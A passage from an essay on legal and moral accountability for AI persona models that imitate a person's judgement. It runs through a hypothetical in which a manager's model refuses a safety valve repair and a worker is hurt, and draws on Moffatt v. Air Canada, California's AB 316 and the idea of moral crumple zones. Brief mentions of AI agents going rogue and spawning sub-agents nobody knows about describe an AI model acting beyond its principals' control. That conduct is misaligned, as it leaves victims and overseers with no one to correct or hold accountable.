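| The firm | Can explain why it used the model | Yes, if it was careless | Can face fines, and its managers can lose their jobs | Can limit the model or switch it off |
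| The vendor | Can explain how it built the model | Possibly, if a defect or its own carelessness contributed | Can lose the contract | Can change the model for all its customers |
| Okafor, the nominal approver | Can say only that he pressed "confirm" | The firm normally pays for his carelessness too | The easiest to dismiss, though he had little control | Can read the files, if the firm gives him time |

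No one involved can explain why the model recommended waiting, since Moreau never saw the request and Okafor didn't read it. The model may have done so because Moreau often postponed small repairs, or because the underlying language model tends to present waiting as prudent. If Delgado's lawyer asks the model for reasons, it will probably produce fluent ones that nobody can check. People also invent reasons after the fact, but if Moreau had made the decision, the lawyer could at least have asked her what she had read that morning and compared her answer with other people's.

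Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, define moral accountability as people's duty to give one another reasons. Their example of a gap is a doctor who makes a diagnosis but can't explain her reasons to the patient. They treat the duty of public bodies separately, because AI can shift discretion from officials to technical staff, often at private companies, whom citizens find harder to question. If a city used a persona model of its planning officer, an applicant who was refused a permit could have the same difficulty questioning the technical staff behind the model.

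### Who pays

Existing law handles payment much better. Decades before companies put chatbots on their websites, courts were holding businesses to what their computers did. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) cites an American case from 1972 in which the court said, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

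Air Canada tried to escape this principle. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

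Moffatt won because the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Sookman thinks it might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and he expects later cases to examine such evidence closely. He also mentions a report that the chatbot didn't use AI. The decision is therefore weak authority on what counts as carelessness with a persona model, but the tribunal clearly rejected the idea that a company's software can be responsible in the company's place.

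California has since written a similar rule into statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 316 on October 13, 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The full text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

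The exceptions answer an objection from business groups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, who feared that an earlier version would exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won by blaming an AI's autonomy. It also stressed that victims must still prove every element of their case. AB 316 thus removes a defense, but other law determines who pays.

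Delgado could sue both the firm, which used the model, and the vendor, which developed it. Neither could defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The firm might argue that an update from the vendor caused the refusal, and the vendor might reply that nobody should have used a model of one manager's buying habits for safety equipment. Delgado would have a strong case against at least the firm, because the firm's only human check on a safety valve lasted a few seconds.

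Delgado's claim would be much weaker if everyone had been careful. If the firm had tested the model thoroughly and a freak error had still hurt her, she might get nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm other people. Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of carelessness, would cover such cases, but it would also discourage some useful systems. Juries may partly solve the problem without a change in the law. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

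A victim also has to find someone to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI agents can create further agents, often for a single task, and that the person legally responsible may not know these agents exist. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a flood of economic activity with no responsible entity behind it. Delgado knows whose compressor burst, but if a stranger's double of Moreau deceives a supplier, the supplier usually has no claim on her firm and may never discover who ran the double. Even when the victim knows who is responsible, a waiver can block the claim, as in some directed trusts.

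### Punishment and the responsibility gap

Delgado may also want whoever refused the valve to face consequences. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't sufficiently predict or control its behaviour.
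3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies similar reasoning to criminal law. An AI agent can't be guilty because it has no legal personhood or intent, and its developer may not have been able to predict what it would do, so there may be no one responsible for a crime the agent commits. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when others misuse the models or the models go rogue.

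Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives a good reply to the worry about such gaps. He imagines an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame even though the vehicle was unpredictable, because she should have taken precautions before releasing it. Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. He challenges those who worry about gaps to specify when that happens, and doubts that such gaps would matter much.

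On this view, a manager is probably to blame for Delgado's injury, having either let a persona model make decisions about safety equipment or failed to check whether it was doing so. To be at fault, the manager didn't need to foresee this particular refusal, only that a model of Moreau's purchasing might delay an urgent repair.

The case is harder for a firm when many people each played a small part. Someone in IT changed a setting, Moreau didn't object, the vendor's salesman called the product suitable for approvals, and Okafor trusted all of them. Königs sets this "problem of many hands" aside because it also arises without AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in responsibility before learning machines did, but think AI creates new versions of them. They say these gaps matter because people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive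 to prevent harm, and victims who find nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat.

Shareholders can vote out a director without blaming her for anything, merely because they no longer trust her judgement. A firm can switch off a persona model just as freely, but the threat of being switched off doesn't make the model careful the way the threat of dismissal may make a manager careful. If the firm then builds a new model from the same records, the replacement will be much like the original. Someone who controls the model must therefore be at risk of losing their position.

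### The human who takes the blame

Okafor's post is at risk. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. Such an operator is a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology and the people behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a vital tank, and the indirect readings misled the operators. Okafor's screen may similarly show him the model's recommendation without the valve's inspection report.

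Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to pilots who were more used to monitoring than to flying by hand. They had less than four and a half minutes to recover. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish cites research finding that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases. Someone who has confirmed thousands of good recommendations is likewise poorly prepared to catch a bad one.

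Persona models can also put the person they imitate in the crumple zone. The refusal carried Moreau's name and sounded like her. *Cognitive Digital Twins* describes this risk for Maya, the worker whose model attends meetings for her. Colleagues might blame Maya because the model acted "as her", while its provider might deny responsibility on the grounds that the model adapted to her data.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made real mistakes. Naming one responsible human also makes it clear who has the last word, as American aviation rules do by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits were brought against its manufacturer. Elish's evidence concerns press coverage and public perception, not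 who pays in court. Delgado's lawyer would rather sue the firm than Okafor, but the firm could dismiss Okafor long before any trial. Whether his dismissal would be fair depends on whether he had the time, information and power to refuse.

### Who can change the model

After Moffatt complained, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An organisation that controls its software can prevent a repeat by updating it. But correcting a persona model may conflict with its purpose, which is to imitate a specific person. If Moreau really would have postponed the valve, the firm has to make the model less like her to make it safer.

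Anyone who can repair the model can also change it for other reasons. Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying language model. The old and new versions each match Moreau's decisions on 184 of 200 past requests, so their fidelity scores are the same. But the new version repeats only four of the old one's 16 errors and makes 12 new ones, so the two versions disagree on 24 requests. The firm will get a different answer on about one request in eight, though neither Moreau nor the board agreed to any change.

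The choice of records can matter just as much. If the firm supplies mainly Moreau's emails from a year when cash was short, the model may approve less spending than she would now. Changing the prompt is easier still. A finance manager could add a line telling the model to favour savings this quarter, and the resulting refusals would still go out in Moreau's name. Outsiders may also manipulate the model's inputs.

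Moreau still formally holds her authority, but in practice the vendor and the finance manager have acquired some of it and can use it without persuading her. By contrast, an executive who wants a human deputy to be stricter has to tell the deputy, who can object or warn Moreau.

The vendor also controls whether the model exists. Worth, a business magazine, reported on a 2026 panel about AI models of the dead. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told the audience that the company that built or hosts such a model is always a third party to a conversation with it, even though the conversation seems to involve only two. Meredith Ringel Morris, whose work on generative ghosts also covers models of the living, imagined a company that learns how attached a customer is to a model of his grandfather and demands $5,000 a month to keep it running.

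A company that must consult a dead founder's model would be an even better target. Samuel Ortiz's LLC has to put every major decision about Edith's trust to her model. If the vendor raised its price tenfold, Ortiz would have to pay, ask a court for help or break the operating agreement. Edith could have avoided this by naming a human to decide whenever the model is unavailable.

A firm can reduce the vendor's power by running its own copy of a model and refusing updates. It would then need staff who can maintain the copy, and it would miss later corrections. The firm's managers would still control the prompt and the records.

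### Consent to being imitated

Moreau's model needs permission from her and from the firm, and someone who signs a form headed "digital twin consent" could easily think the form covers both permissions.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* proposes dividing the person's own consent further, into separate permissions for collecting data, building the model, running simulations, letting the model act and sharing it. Maya could let her model draft messages but not send them, or attend meetings but not accept deadlines. The paper also warns of "shadow twins", which companies build without the person's knowledge from data they already hold. An employer could use one to predict whether a worker will join a union. A shadow twin can do harm without decision authority, because the employer can act on its predictions.

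An employee's consent may not be freely given. If Moreau's firm makes a persona model a condition of promotion, her signature shows mainly that she wanted the promotion. The paper therefore argues that people should be able to refuse without losing access to work, education or care. This would be a loss for the firm, since the colleagues who refuse may be the ones whose knowledge it most wants to keep.

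Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. If Moreau's records sit in a searchable database, the firm can delete them quickly. If a builder has used them to fine-tune a model, their influence is spread across the model's internal numbers, and the safest remedy may be to retire it. European data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and erase personal data, but *Cognitive Digital Twins* notes that these rights are hard to exercise over what a model has inferred. These rights may also conflict with accountability. Delgado's lawyer needs the records that show why the model refused the valve, even if Moreau wants them deleted. The firm could stop using the model at once and keep a sealed copy until the lawsuit ends.

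Withdrawing consent shouldn't cancel what the model has already done. A supplier who shipped a pump in April needs payment even if Moreau withdraws her consent in May.

Likeness laws, which vary by state in America, give some people another way to stop an imitation, but they mainly restrict the commercial use of someone's name, face or voice. They apply more clearly to an advertisement with a fake Moreau than to a purchasing program that never shows her face. Whoever runs the program might avoid a likeness claim by removing her name and voice, and still imitate her judgement. The people affected would then also lose the clue that they were dealing with a copy of her.

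*A Right to Be Left Dead* explains that rights protecting dignity generally end at death, but that some states treat a dead person's identity as property. Louisiana's 2022 law lets the owner of that property block unauthorised commercial use, including by digital replicas, for fifty years after the death. New York's 2020 law covers realistic computer-generated performances by people such as actors and singers, so it would not protect a head of operations who had died.

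Such rights can work. Worth recounts that the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued a podcast in January 2024 over an AI-generated comedy special in his style. The settlement three months later permanently barred the podcast from using his image, voice or likeness. But an estate's consent isn't the dead person's. Heirs who own Edith's likeness could license a model she would have hated, or suppress one she wanted. *A Right to Be Left Dead* recommends a narrow right that lasts for a limited time and allows people to leave instructions in their wills.

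In 2025, an Arizona court played a video in which an AI avatar of Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, forgave the man who had killed him more than three years earlier. Pelkey's sister and her husband had made the avatar. The judge praised the video and imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, a year more than the state had requested. The avatar had no authority over the sentence, but the judge heard words in Pelkey's voice that Pelkey could not approve or correct.

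### What safeguards restore and what they cost

A narrow written mandate would have done most to protect Delgado. It might let Moreau's model approve spare parts up to $5,000 but require a human to decide on anything that affects safety. It should name the manager who granted the power, so that the firm knows whom to question or remove if the grant was reckless. Written limits also help a court decide who should pay, because it can see whether anyone exceeded them. However, more requests would have to wait for a person, and staff may split a large order into several small ones to stay under the limit.

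Disclosure mainly helps people get an explanation. If each message states whether it came from Moreau, her model, or a human using the model, the recipient knows whom to ask. Executives may resist labels, because people rate answers lower when they think AI wrote them. A company might also use labels as an excuse, printing "may contain errors" under every message and trying to leave customers with the loss, though Air Canada apparently didn't rely on terms disclaiming its chatbot's answers. A label would not have helped Delgado, who never saw a message.

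Logs should record the model's version, its prompt, the records it used, its permissions and what each human did, so that people can reconstruct how the refusal happened. They help victims prove their claims and engineers find what to repair, but they don't reveal the model's reasons. They expose private emails and let managers monitor staff. A company may also dislike logs because one showing that Okafor spent four seconds on the file would help Delgado, so lawmakers may have to require them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but few victims of an internal decision will have anything similar.

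An expiry date makes somebody decide again whether the model should keep its power. This is most useful for changing future conduct, because the firm has to look at what went wrong before it renews the mandate. The mandate should also lapse whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model, until the firm has tested the new version. If Moreau spends five minutes on each of 200 test requests, every renewal takes her almost 17 hours. A firm that finds this too much work will be tempted to renew without testing, which would make the expiry date a formality.

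The plant supervisor knew more about the worn valve than anyone else. A right to contest the refusal, with an answer from a human within a day, might have prevented the accident. *Cognitive Digital Twins* argues that people should be able to object that a model is out of date or has exceeded its permission without having to prove a technical fault. With a right to contest, someone again has to give reasons for the decision, and a mistake can be corrected before it causes harm. But staff have to hear the objections, and some people will object to every refusal. The right also does little for an employee who drops an idea after a discouraging chat with a model of their boss.

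A human who is free to refuse can restore more accountability than any other safeguard, because that person can give reasons and fairly face consequences for a bad decision. A law that keeps AI off company boards doesn't guarantee that freedom, since a director can just repeat what a model recommends. To be free to refuse, the person needs the full file, enough time to read it, and no penalty for disagreeing with the model. If Okafor needed ten minutes for each of his forty daily requests, he would spend almost seven hours a day on them, and the model would save the firm very little.

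The firm could have him read only the requests that involve safety or large sums, and occasionally insert a bad recommendation to test whether he catches it. For the other requests, it would be more honest to remove his "confirm" button and record that the manager who gave the model its authority answers for the results.
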